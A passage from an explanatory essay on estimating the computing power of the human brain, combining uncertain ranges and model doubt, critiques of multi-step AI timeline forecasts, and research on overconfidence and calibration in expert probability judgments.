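A second version uses the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that classifying as well as a person would take 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's nerve cells, so the task would use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶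 FLOP/s. He describes both assumptions as very made-up, and other values for them give estimates from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The *limit method* uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to imitate the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7×10²¹ bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to imitate such a step, then 7×10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to imitate the brain.

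Carlsmith extends his comparison with the old bridge to show why the two "ifs" matter. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, you can't work out from the weight of the mortar how many bricks would replace the steel. The brain may likewise compute in ways unlike FLOP, and in theory any computation can be done with almost no erasing of bits. He is more persuaded by a related argument that the brain is far from the physical limit. A single spike in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so there is little reason to expect the brain to do more than one FLOP's worth of computation with that minimum energy.

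Finally, the *communication method* compares how fast the brain and a computer move information, and assumes their computing power is in a similar ratio. Carlsmith has not checked these estimates and puts little weight on them.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses, at 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
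| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifier and visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7×10²¹ |
| Communication | Nvidia's V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Eight supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

All of these are ways of counting the old bridge's bricks, so the minimum could still be lower than every number in the table.

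### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, given the right software, and he gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. His probability that the requirement falls within the six orders of magnitude in between could be anything up to nearly 50%.

He goes further in an appendix, but for a narrower question. There he imagines a model of the brain with a unit for every nerve cell and a connection for every synapse, which perform the brain's tasks by playing roughly the same roles as the originals. These are Carlsmith's probabilities for the minimum compute that would run such a model:

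| FLOP/s | Probability | Running total | Some of his reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% | 15% | Nerve cells may fire less often than he assumed, or one FLOP may cover several spikes |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% | 45% | The usual assumption of one operation per spike, with everything else cheap |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% | 75% | Room for learning and for more complex cells |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% | 95% | Synapses may need updating every millisecond or faster, and there may be mistakes he hasn't thought of |
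| Above 10²¹ | 5% | 100% | The experts, or the whole approach, may be wrong |

In the table, he gives only 45% to 10¹⁵ or less, while in his first conclusion he gives it more than 50%. The two are consistent because the table covers only brain-like models, while the conclusion covers any method of performing the tasks. A brain-like model that performs the tasks is one such method, so he must think it at least 45% likely that 10¹⁵ is enough for some method. The possibility that a method unlike the brain needs less can only raise that figure. By the same reasoning, since he gives 5% to a brain-like model needing more than 10²¹, his probability that every method needs more than 10²¹ can be at most 5%, which is consistent with his "less than 10%".

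In an appendix, Carlsmith gives only 60% probability to the range readers usually take from the report, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with 15% below it and 25% above. A 90% interval with 5% at each end would run from below 10¹³ to 10²¹, at least twice as wide in orders of magnitude. Quoting 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as almost certain to contain the answer therefore overstates his confidence.

He also warns that the probabilities are not very robust, because they kept changing as he encountered new evidence, even in the last stages of the project. In the terms used earlier, they have low resilience.

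No estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced his range. Another researcher, who spent several months on the question and used different sources and reasoning, also estimated about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This agreement gives some support to the middle of the range but less to the upper end, because two people who read the same field can share its mistakes.

### Combining the three factors

Carlsmith got 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ by multiplying the three factors' low ends together and then their high ends. That would be right if the errors in the three factors always went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, all three factors are unlikely to be near their low ends at once, so the range for the product should be narrower.

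To illustrate how much narrower, we can treat each of his three ranges as a 90% interval, although he doesn't say how likely the true values are to lie inside them. Exponents are easiest to work with, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. We also assume that each exponent follows a normal distribution centred on the middle of its range.

| Factor | Range | Exponents | Middle | Half-width |
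|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 14 to 15 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 |

The middles add up to 14.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 15, so the median is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For independent errors, the half-widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

The 90% interval for the exponent is therefore 15 ± 1.22, or 13.8 to 16.2. This corresponds to 6×10¹³ to 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the top of the range is about 280 times the bottom instead of 10,000 times.

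We can use the same sum to see which factor is worth investigating. FLOP per spike contributes 1 of the 1.5 under the square root, or two-thirds of the uncertainty. Counting the synapses exactly would be easier than measuring FLOP per spike, but it would shrink the interval only to between 7.6×10¹³ and 1.3×10¹⁶. If we learned instead that imitating a spike takes exactly 10 FLOP, the interval would shrink to between 2×10¹⁴ and 5×10¹⁵.

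The average here is about 4.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than four times the median, because a few very large possible values raise it. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only "best guess: 4×10¹⁵" may think the true value is as likely to be above that as below. Under these assumptions, it has only about a 20% chance of being above.

### Errors that go together

The independence assumption is doubtful. Carlsmith lists many reasons why his range might be too low, but he points out that they tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it less likely that at least one is right than if they were independent. If synapses do complicated computation that nobody can simplify, then the branches that carry signals into the cell probably do too. He also has the impression that some experts consistently favour simple models and others complicated ones. If the first group is wrong about one part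 of the brain, it may well be wrong about the others.

*Correlation* measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move in step. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, the half-width of the result becomes

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 2ρ(0.5×0.5 + 0.5×1 + 0.5×1)) = √(1.5 + 2.5ρ).

With ρ = 1 this is √4 = 2, and we are back to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

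| Correlation | 90% interval (FLOP/s) | Chance of less than 10¹⁴ | Chance of more than 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×10¹³ to 1.7×10¹⁶ | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2×10¹³ to 5×10¹⁶ | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 21% | 5% |

Every row uses the same input ranges and has a median of 10¹⁵. Only the assumed correlation changes, but the chance of a value below 10¹⁴ more than doubles from the first row to the last, and the chance of a value above 10¹⁷ grows more than tenfold. Correlation matters most for the unlikely values, which may be the ones the reader cares about. If an author publishes three ranges and a final probability without stating the assumed correlation, readers can't reproduce the result.

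Some errors may also cancel. The brain has a fixed energy supply, so if it has more synapses than we think, each may receive fewer spikes than we think. A correlation of −0.5 between synapse count and spike rate, with FLOP per spike independent of both, would narrow the half-width from 1.22 to 1.12. The effect is small because FLOP per spike is the largest uncertainty.

Byrnes's graphics card, at 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, is just below the 10¹⁴ threshold in the table. He gave it a 75% chance of being enough, partly by adjusting Carlsmith's numbers. Someone who left those numbers unchanged could still give a probability higher than 9% to 21%, because those figures are only the chances that a brain-like model would need less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That much compute could also be enough if somebody finds a better design than the brain's.

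### Doubt about the calculation itself

The 0.4% chance of needing more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s accounts only for uncertainty about the inputs. It assumes that counting spikes is the right way to estimate the computation needed, and model doubt covers the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

Carlsmith describes a plausible alternative in which each synapse has to be updated at regular intervals, whether or not a spike arrives. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Estimating the original three ranges more carefully would not have revealed this possibility, because the calculation has no term for updates that happen without a spike.

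Suppose an author gives 80% to the spike-counting calculation with independent errors, and 20% to a rival that puts half its weight above 10¹⁷. The chance of needing more than 10¹⁷ is then

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%.

The probability was 0.4% before, and almost all of the new figure comes from the rival model. Even a 2% chance that the rival model is right would raise the probability from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

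The middle of the distribution moves much less. If the rival is a bell curve as wide as the original but centred on 10¹⁷, the median of the mixture rises from 10¹⁵ to about 1.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the top of the 90% interval rises from 1.7×10¹⁶ to about 3×10¹⁷. An author who only wants a best guess can therefore largely ignore a 20% doubt about the model, but needs to account for it before telling a government that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s will almost certainly be enough.

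Carlsmith's own probability for more than 10¹⁷ is higher still, at 25%. An author would have to give this rival a probability of about 50% to reach that figure. Carlsmith didn't calculate his figure this way, but his reasons for the ranges above 10¹⁷ include the possibility of unknown mistakes, and he writes that long tails seem appropriate when so much is uncertain.

The estimate might also be too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, without knowing how it works. The chip has 2×10¹⁰ transistors and its clock ticks 10⁹ times per second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This is 200,000 times too high, because it takes many transistors to do one FLOP. If synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic units, the spike-counting estimate for the brain is also far too high. A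 forecast that allows only for larger rival estimates will be lopsided, so it helps to also ask what would make the answer much smaller.

The general formula comes from a paper about disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake, so one in a billion is only the probability if their argument is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

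P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In the example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is the product of these, one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

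Ord and colleagues separate three ways for an argument to fail, each with a historical example:

- The *theory* may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The *model* may leave something out even though the theory is sound. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.
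- The *calculation* may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

For the brain, the theory is that signals between cells are what matters, and the model is the choice to count spikes instead of milliseconds. The calculation only multiplies three numbers and is easy to check, so nearly all of the doubt should be about the theory and the model. Calculation errors matter more in a case that Ord and colleagues discuss, a safety analysis for a particle collider that needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk that the analysis was meant to rule out.

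The formula's main weakness is that it needs values for P(A) and P(X | not A), and nobody has good data on either. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are out of reach, so they look for rough lower bounds on the chance of a flaw. One such bound is an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals retract papers only for flaws that are both serious and noticeable, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. In an unsettled area like brain compute, where experts disagree about which things to count, a chance of a flaw in the tens of percent seems more realistic than 1%.

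Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about a model generally makes us less certain without showing which way to move a probability, but they argue that the direction is clear at the extremes. If a report gives one in a billion, practically any other figure is higher, so doubt can only push the probability up. Likewise, it pulls very high probabilities down. In the middle of the scale, a tiny doubt makes little difference, as in their example of a change from 10% to 10.001%. With a doubt of 20%, even a moderate probability can move by several percentage points if the rival model gives a very different answer.

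They recommend independent arguments as the best way to reduce the doubt, since a second argument can still hold if the first fails. This is a good reason to use four methods on the brain instead of one. The limit method helps most because it doesn't depend on how synapses work. The retina estimates help less because they differ by more than the width of the range they are supposed to check.

### Multiplying the chances of many steps

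Some forecasts multiply probabilities instead of quantities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) asked how likely it is that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had succeeded. The first five were:

- algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute (60%)
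- a way to train them faster than people learn (40%)
- running costs below $25 per hour for the equivalent of one person (16%)
- cheap and capable robots (60%)
- much greater production of chips and electricity (46%)

These probabilities multiply to about 1%. The other five steps are that war, pandemic, economic depression and other disruptions don't delay the result beyond 2043. The chance that all five steps hold is 38%, which brings the total down to 0.4%.

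The probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, even if the steps are strongly related. Disputes about this method are over whether people can estimate these conditional probabilities well and whether every step is necessary.

Critics of such forecasts call the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. They think people estimating a later step don't imagine vividly enough a world in which all the earlier steps have succeeded. If excellent algorithms and very low running costs arrive by the 2030s, AI research has gone much better than expected, so the later steps should look much easier too. People also tend to give each step a middling probability. If you think a step has a 60% chance, splitting it in two should give halves of about 77% each. If you give each half a cautious-sounding 70% instead,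 the total drops to 49%, and further splitting can lower it as far as you like. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

The other objection is that the steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the number of chips needed. In the brain calculation, the chance that the number of synapses, the spike rate and the FLOP per spike are all at or below their medians is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% if they are independent. But the chance that their product is at or below its median of 10¹⁵ is 50%, because a high value of one factor can offset a low value of another. Treating the three as separate requirements would therefore give 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a 12.5% chance of being enough, instead of 50%.

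Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for the connections between steps. Their 46% for chip production assumes that the algorithms and the low running costs exist, and they say it would be far lower otherwise. Their figure for war is the chance that no war delays the result past 2043, which is higher than the chance that no war breaks out. They also say that their definition is demanding, and that they would give higher probabilities for AI that was only as intelligent as people. They ask critics to put their own numbers into the framework. A total above 10% requires an average of about 80% per step, which they find hard to justify.

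The reply deals fairly well with the charge that they ignored correlation, though outsiders can't check whether they raised the later probabilities enough. It deals less well with the objection that steps can compensate for one another. One critic declined to give numbers because he couldn't tell what several of the steps meant on their own. If algorithms and compute can substitute for each other, "algorithms good enough" has no definite probability until somebody specifies how much compute the algorithms may use. Requiring realistic amounts of compute helps a little, but the amount is still vague, and running costs appear again as a separate step.

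A total of 0.4% means being 99.6% sure that the event won't happen. The authors also defend this low total as a result of modesty, since they are unsure about every step and have said so, but multiplying ten probabilities that each express uncertainty can produce a very confident forecast.

The estimate of brain compute affects this forecast through the third step, to which the authors assigned their lowest probability. A critic read them as assuming that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, five or six orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's median. A reader who prefers 10¹⁵ might raise that step from 16% to 80%, increasing the total fivefold to 2%. Raising the step to 100% would bring the total to only 2.5%, so a reader who thinks the answer should be 20% must disagree with the authors about several steps or about the method.

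The formula for model doubt can account for uncertainty about the method. Suppose a reader finds the ten-step argument mostly convincing but gives it a 10% chance of having the wrong structure, and would put the probability at 30% if it does. The total is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.4%. This is still low, but it is more than eight times the published 0.4%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that these were the wrong steps to multiply.

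## How well individuals' probabilities and ranges have held up

People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to research summarised in Haran's doctoral dissertation. The brain compute calculation above treated each factor's range as a 90% interval. If the people who set such ranges are as overconfident as the people studied, the resulting range will be too narrow, however carefully the factors are combined.

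### Students and almanac questions

The best-known experiment is in Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969 and which Cambridge University Press put online in 2013. Alpert and Raiffa questioned students on Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, such as the proportion of students who prefer bourbon to Scotch, a student gave five values. Three divided the possibilities into four parts the student judged equally likely, and the other two marked the extremes. Half of the true values should have fallen in the middle two parts, but only a third did.

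The extremes did worse. Alpert and Raiffa defined them differently for different subgroups, and Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the whole field, give the results:

| Range the students had to give | Ranges | Should miss | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 99% | 880 | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 500 | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum to maximum possible value | 700 | almost none | 47% |
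| "Astonishingly low" to "astonishingly high" | 700 | very few | 38% |

Misses were about as common with limits at 0.1% as with limits at 1%, though they should have been ten times rarer. Students seem to have given much the same "very wide" range whatever probability the question specified. An author who labels a range for compute "99%" instead of "90%" should therefore check that the range is actually wider.

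Other researchers found that the obvious remedies didn't help much. Hession and McCarthy told 37 graduate students to check that their middle ranges captured half the probability. Most of those who checked made the range narrower, and the students' 98% intervals missed the true value 47% of the time. Brown gave 31 people historical data with each of 14 questions, including eight years of the consumer price index for a question about its next value. Their 98% intervals still missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, copying the lowest and highest past values would have produced no misses.

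These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a researcher can make almost anyone look overconfident by picking a few surprising facts, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia (an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues). People did better when the quantities were more familiar. When Alpert and Raiffa asked students two questions about the preferences of their own group, the true value fell outside 17% of the students' extreme ranges. Selvidge found miss rates of 7% to 10% with similar questions. These rates are still several times the 2% expected of well-calibrated ranges.

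Pitz asked people for a central range with a one-third chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained 47% of the ages of famous people, 27% of the heights of well-known buildings and 23% of the populations of countries, so they were too narrow for the quantities people knew least about. Several of the experiments found that people give wider ranges when they know less, but they don't widen them enough. Brain compute is probably closer to the quantities people know least about.

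### How the question changes the range

One explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. If so, the way a researcher asks for a range should affect the answer, and it does.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004) compares ways of asking people about uncertain quantities. People were substantially overconfident when they gave a low and a high estimate for questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, but much less so when they chose between two possible answers and rated their confidence. Asking for the two ends of an interval separately also helps. For an 80% interval, you can ask for a number that the person is 90% sure is too low, then one that she is 90% sure is too high. Both methods should produce the same interval, but in one comparison the intervals contained the true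 value 57% of the time when people gave the ends separately and 39% when they gave the whole interval at once.

Some of the overconfidence could come from interval widths that vary too much, even if they are right on average. Suppose half of a person's 80% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but for normally distributed errors the hit rate is about 71%, because narrowing an interval lowers its hit rate more than widening it by the same amount raises it. Soll and Klayman found this effect, but they also found that the main cause of overconfidence is ranges that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. A 90% interval at 40% of its proper width would contain the true value about 49% of the time, close to the figure in Haran's summary.

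People are better calibrated when they assign probabilities to values they are given than when they have to produce the values. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked small groups about the same 20 quantities in different ways. When one group gave 1% and 99% values for each quantity, 34% of the answers fell outside that range. Another group gave the probability that the quantity was above each of five stated values, and only 5% of the answers fell outside the 98% range implied by their probabilities. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman and colleagues had people produce ranges and also judge the probability that the same ranges contained the answer. The overconfidence almost disappeared in the second task. In Haran's method, people assign a probability to each of a set of intervals that cover all the possible values, which reduces overconfidence and sometimes removes it.

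Both compute forecasts already use the better format. Byrnes gave a probability that a particular machine is enough, and Carlsmith's appendix gives a probability to each of five ranges of FLOP/s. But in the experiments, the researchers knew the answer and could choose sensible intervals around it, which nobody can do for human-level AI. An author who divides 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ into eight intervals and adds one at each end for everything else may put too little probability at the ends because so few of the intervals are there.

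### When every input is too narrow

In their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues worried about a $3 million study of nuclear reactor safety. At each level of the analysis, the study had taken 5% and 95% limits for failure rates and assumed that the rates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They warned that if each range is too narrow, the errors will compound instead of cancelling.

The brain compute calculation has the same form, so we can use it to see how much this would matter. With independent errors, its three factors gave a 90% interval of 6×10¹³ to 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If every input range were only 40% as wide as it should be, the interval would have to extend 3.06 orders of magnitude on either side of the median instead of 1.22, from 9×10¹¹ to 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chance of needing more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would rise from 0.4% to 14%. If the errors also all went in the same direction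 while the author treated them as independent, the published interval would have only a 31% chance of containing the answer.

Multiplying every published range by 2.5 would be a mistake, however. The 40% figure is from the bad end of the results, and Carlsmith's final probabilities are already spread much wider than the calculation, with 25% on values above 10¹⁷. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a passage in which Alpert and Raiffa rejected a general instruction to widen the middle range because people and questions vary too much.

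Correcting someone else's probabilities has its own problems. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how an analyst could fit a curve to an expert's past answers and use it to correct each new probability. But the corrected probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities may no longer add up to 100%. An expert who suspects that readers will widen her ranges may also narrow them in advance. An author who widens his own range should therefore say by how much.

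### Experts in their own fields

Knowing the subject helps in some fields, but even people who work with weather can be badly overconfident when the question differs from the one they practise on. Weather forecasters predict the next day's high temperature daily and learn the answer the next day. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, their ranges for that temperature missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the intended 25%. But Staël von Holstein asked 28 participants to forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and five-day rainfall, and Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate from the combined forecasts that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% range, which should have missed only 2%.

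Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to estimate how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, since they were all judging the same embankment and had similar training, so this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it appears.

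*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared physicists' long record of published error bars with later values. Its *surprise index* is the fraction of new results more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old result. The index should be about 2% if the old error bars were right and the new measurements were much more precise. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small, which they compare to the overconfidence in psychological experiments.

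These physicists were careful and had instruments, but they could calculate only part of their uncertainty, because repeating a measurement reveals only random errors. To allow for a *systematic error*, one that shifts every reading in the same direction, they had to judge how large a mistake they might have made without noticing. People estimating compute must make much the same judgment about how wrong their model might be, without any readings, and they are unlikely to make it better.

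Agreement between measurements isn't enough either. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today. That makes the second estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain somewhat less reassuring, especially if its author knew of the usual figures before he started. After repeated disappointments, particle physicists began requiring a gap of five standard deviations before announcing a discovery. If errors are normal, chance should produce a gap that large only about once in 3.5 million trials. Physicists use this margin to allow for mistakes that the error bars leave out, not because they believe their chance of being wrong is one in 3.5 million.

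### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If some experts are much better calibrated than others, it makes sense to listen to them more. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, which he calls the classical model. An analyst asks each expert the questions that matter together with a set of test questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. It then works as follows:

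1. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value. These create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
2. The analyst counts how many test answers fell into each bin and calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have had counts at least this far from the ideal. This probability is the *calibration score*.
3. The analyst also calculates an *information score*, which is higher the narrower the expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over the plausible values. Halving every range adds roughly 0.7.
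4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 100% and averages the experts' distributions.

The statistic for step 2 is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of test questions, s is the observed share in a bin and p is the ideal share. The analyst checks it against a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for comparing observed counts with expected ones.

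Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, so the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The cutoff is 0.05, and the information scores are made up. The last column shows each expert's probability that a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI.

| Expert | Counts | Calibration | Information | Weight | Gaming PC enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 68% | 50% |
| Emil | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 32% | 80% |
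| Farah | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0% | 95% |

A simple average of the three gives the gaming PC 75%. Cooke's weights give 0.68 × 50% + 0.32 × 80%, or about 60%. Farah's ranges are the most informative, but they missed eight of 20 answers, too many for any plausible information score to offset, so Farah gets no weight.

Twenty questions aren't enough to rank experts reliably, because small changes in the record can change the weights a lot. If one more correct answer had been above Dora's 95% value, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.38 and her weight from 68% to 49%.

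Critics also object that the method looks best on the questions that set the weights. Colson and Cooke tested this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. On those questions, the weighted combination beat a simple average in 32 of the 33 studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest, the weighted combination still won in 26 studies on calibration multiplied by information. But it was less well calibrated than the simple average, and won because its ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly fears an overconfident estimate of required compute might reasonably prefer the simple average.

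The larger difficulty is finding suitable test questions. An analyst could ask neuroscientists about unpublished synapse counts, and engineers about the training compute of models whose developers are about to publish it. Good answers would show that an expert sets sensible ranges around such facts. They wouldn't show whether she is right to count spikes, and most of the doubt about brain compute is about what to count. The test is still useful for rejecting someone like Farah, who is overconfident even about measurable quantities.

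### Practice, training and rounding

Feedback improves people's ranges but leaves them too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa asked three further groups ten questions, showed them how badly they had done, and urged them to widen their ranges. On ten new questions, the share of true answers outside the 98% ranges, which should be 2%, fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined and from 21% to 9% in the third. Over four sessions with 22 students, Schaefer and Borcherding cut this share from 39% to 12%.

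Their students also tried the method of imaginary successes and failures used earlier to describe resilience, stating how large a sample their knowledge of a proportion was equivalent to. Their results were worse at first, with 50% misses, but better by the end, with 6%. People can apparently learn to say how firm their beliefs are, but someone who first tries it in a published forecast may be far off.

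Longer practice doesn't always bring more improvement. One expert predicted attendance at two cinemas 175 times over more than a year and learned the result each time, but he improved only in the first few days. In a simulated factory, graduate students missed 7% of the time for events one day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three, and they did not improve over 17 simulated days. People who estimate compute face a much longer lag than three days and have no results to learn from.

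Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested whether training on one kind of question carries over to others. They found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their subjects used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training. The 1981 update of the 1976 review, whose summary appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concluded that training helps only to a limited extent and that people are more overconfident on harder yes-or-no questions. Most training uses questions far easier than the one about human-level AI.

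The most relevant later evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The questions were about single events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. The tournaments show that it is at least possible to be better or worse at assigning probabilities to unique events, though *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people doubt anyone can do it at all. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group, in each of four years.

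An 11% improvement would lower an average Brier score of 0.20 to about 0.18. That is a good gain for an hour of training, so an author about to publish a probability for required compute might as well do it. But the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so we can't infer from the gain how much less overconfident the trained forecasters were. The tournament questions also had answers within a few months to about a year, and news kept arriving in the meantime.

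Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They show that, without feedback, a person whose beliefs are perfectly consistent should expect to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You should give heads a 50% chance on each of the next 100 tosses, but you already know that either all or none of them will be heads. Your record will look badly calibrated even though your probabilities were right. The same problem applies to forecasts about the 33 graphics cards mentioned earlier, but it doesn't explain the Harvard students' results, because their questions were mostly unrelated.

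The test of rounding that Lewis relied on also used the tournament data. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts and replaced the numbers with coarser ones that match common verbal expressions. This reduced accuracy, and the loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or short horizons. For example, suppose Byrnes had written "likely" and readers had taken the middle of the IPCC's range, 83%. If 75% is right, this adds 0.08² = 0.0064 to the expected Brier penalty of 0.1875, or about 3%. A forecast of 74% would add only 0.0001. The tournament data don't show whether anyone forecasting brain compute is skilled enough for the second digit to be meaningful.

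### The same event in different words

Surveys show that AI researchers can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

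| Chance reaches | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should have been about the same or earlier, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The wording made more difference than a year of rapid progress in AI, since the previous year's survey had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. One possible reason is that the group asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. That could have made them think harder about obstacles. It could also have made them think of customers who prefer a human, which the question wasn't about.

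The survey also asked for the dates in two ways. Half the respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability for fixed numbers of years ahead. Both sets of answers should describe the same curve, but the fixed-year answers implied later dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the two. This is sensible if neither is known to be better, but it hides the disagreement from anyone who reads only the headline result.

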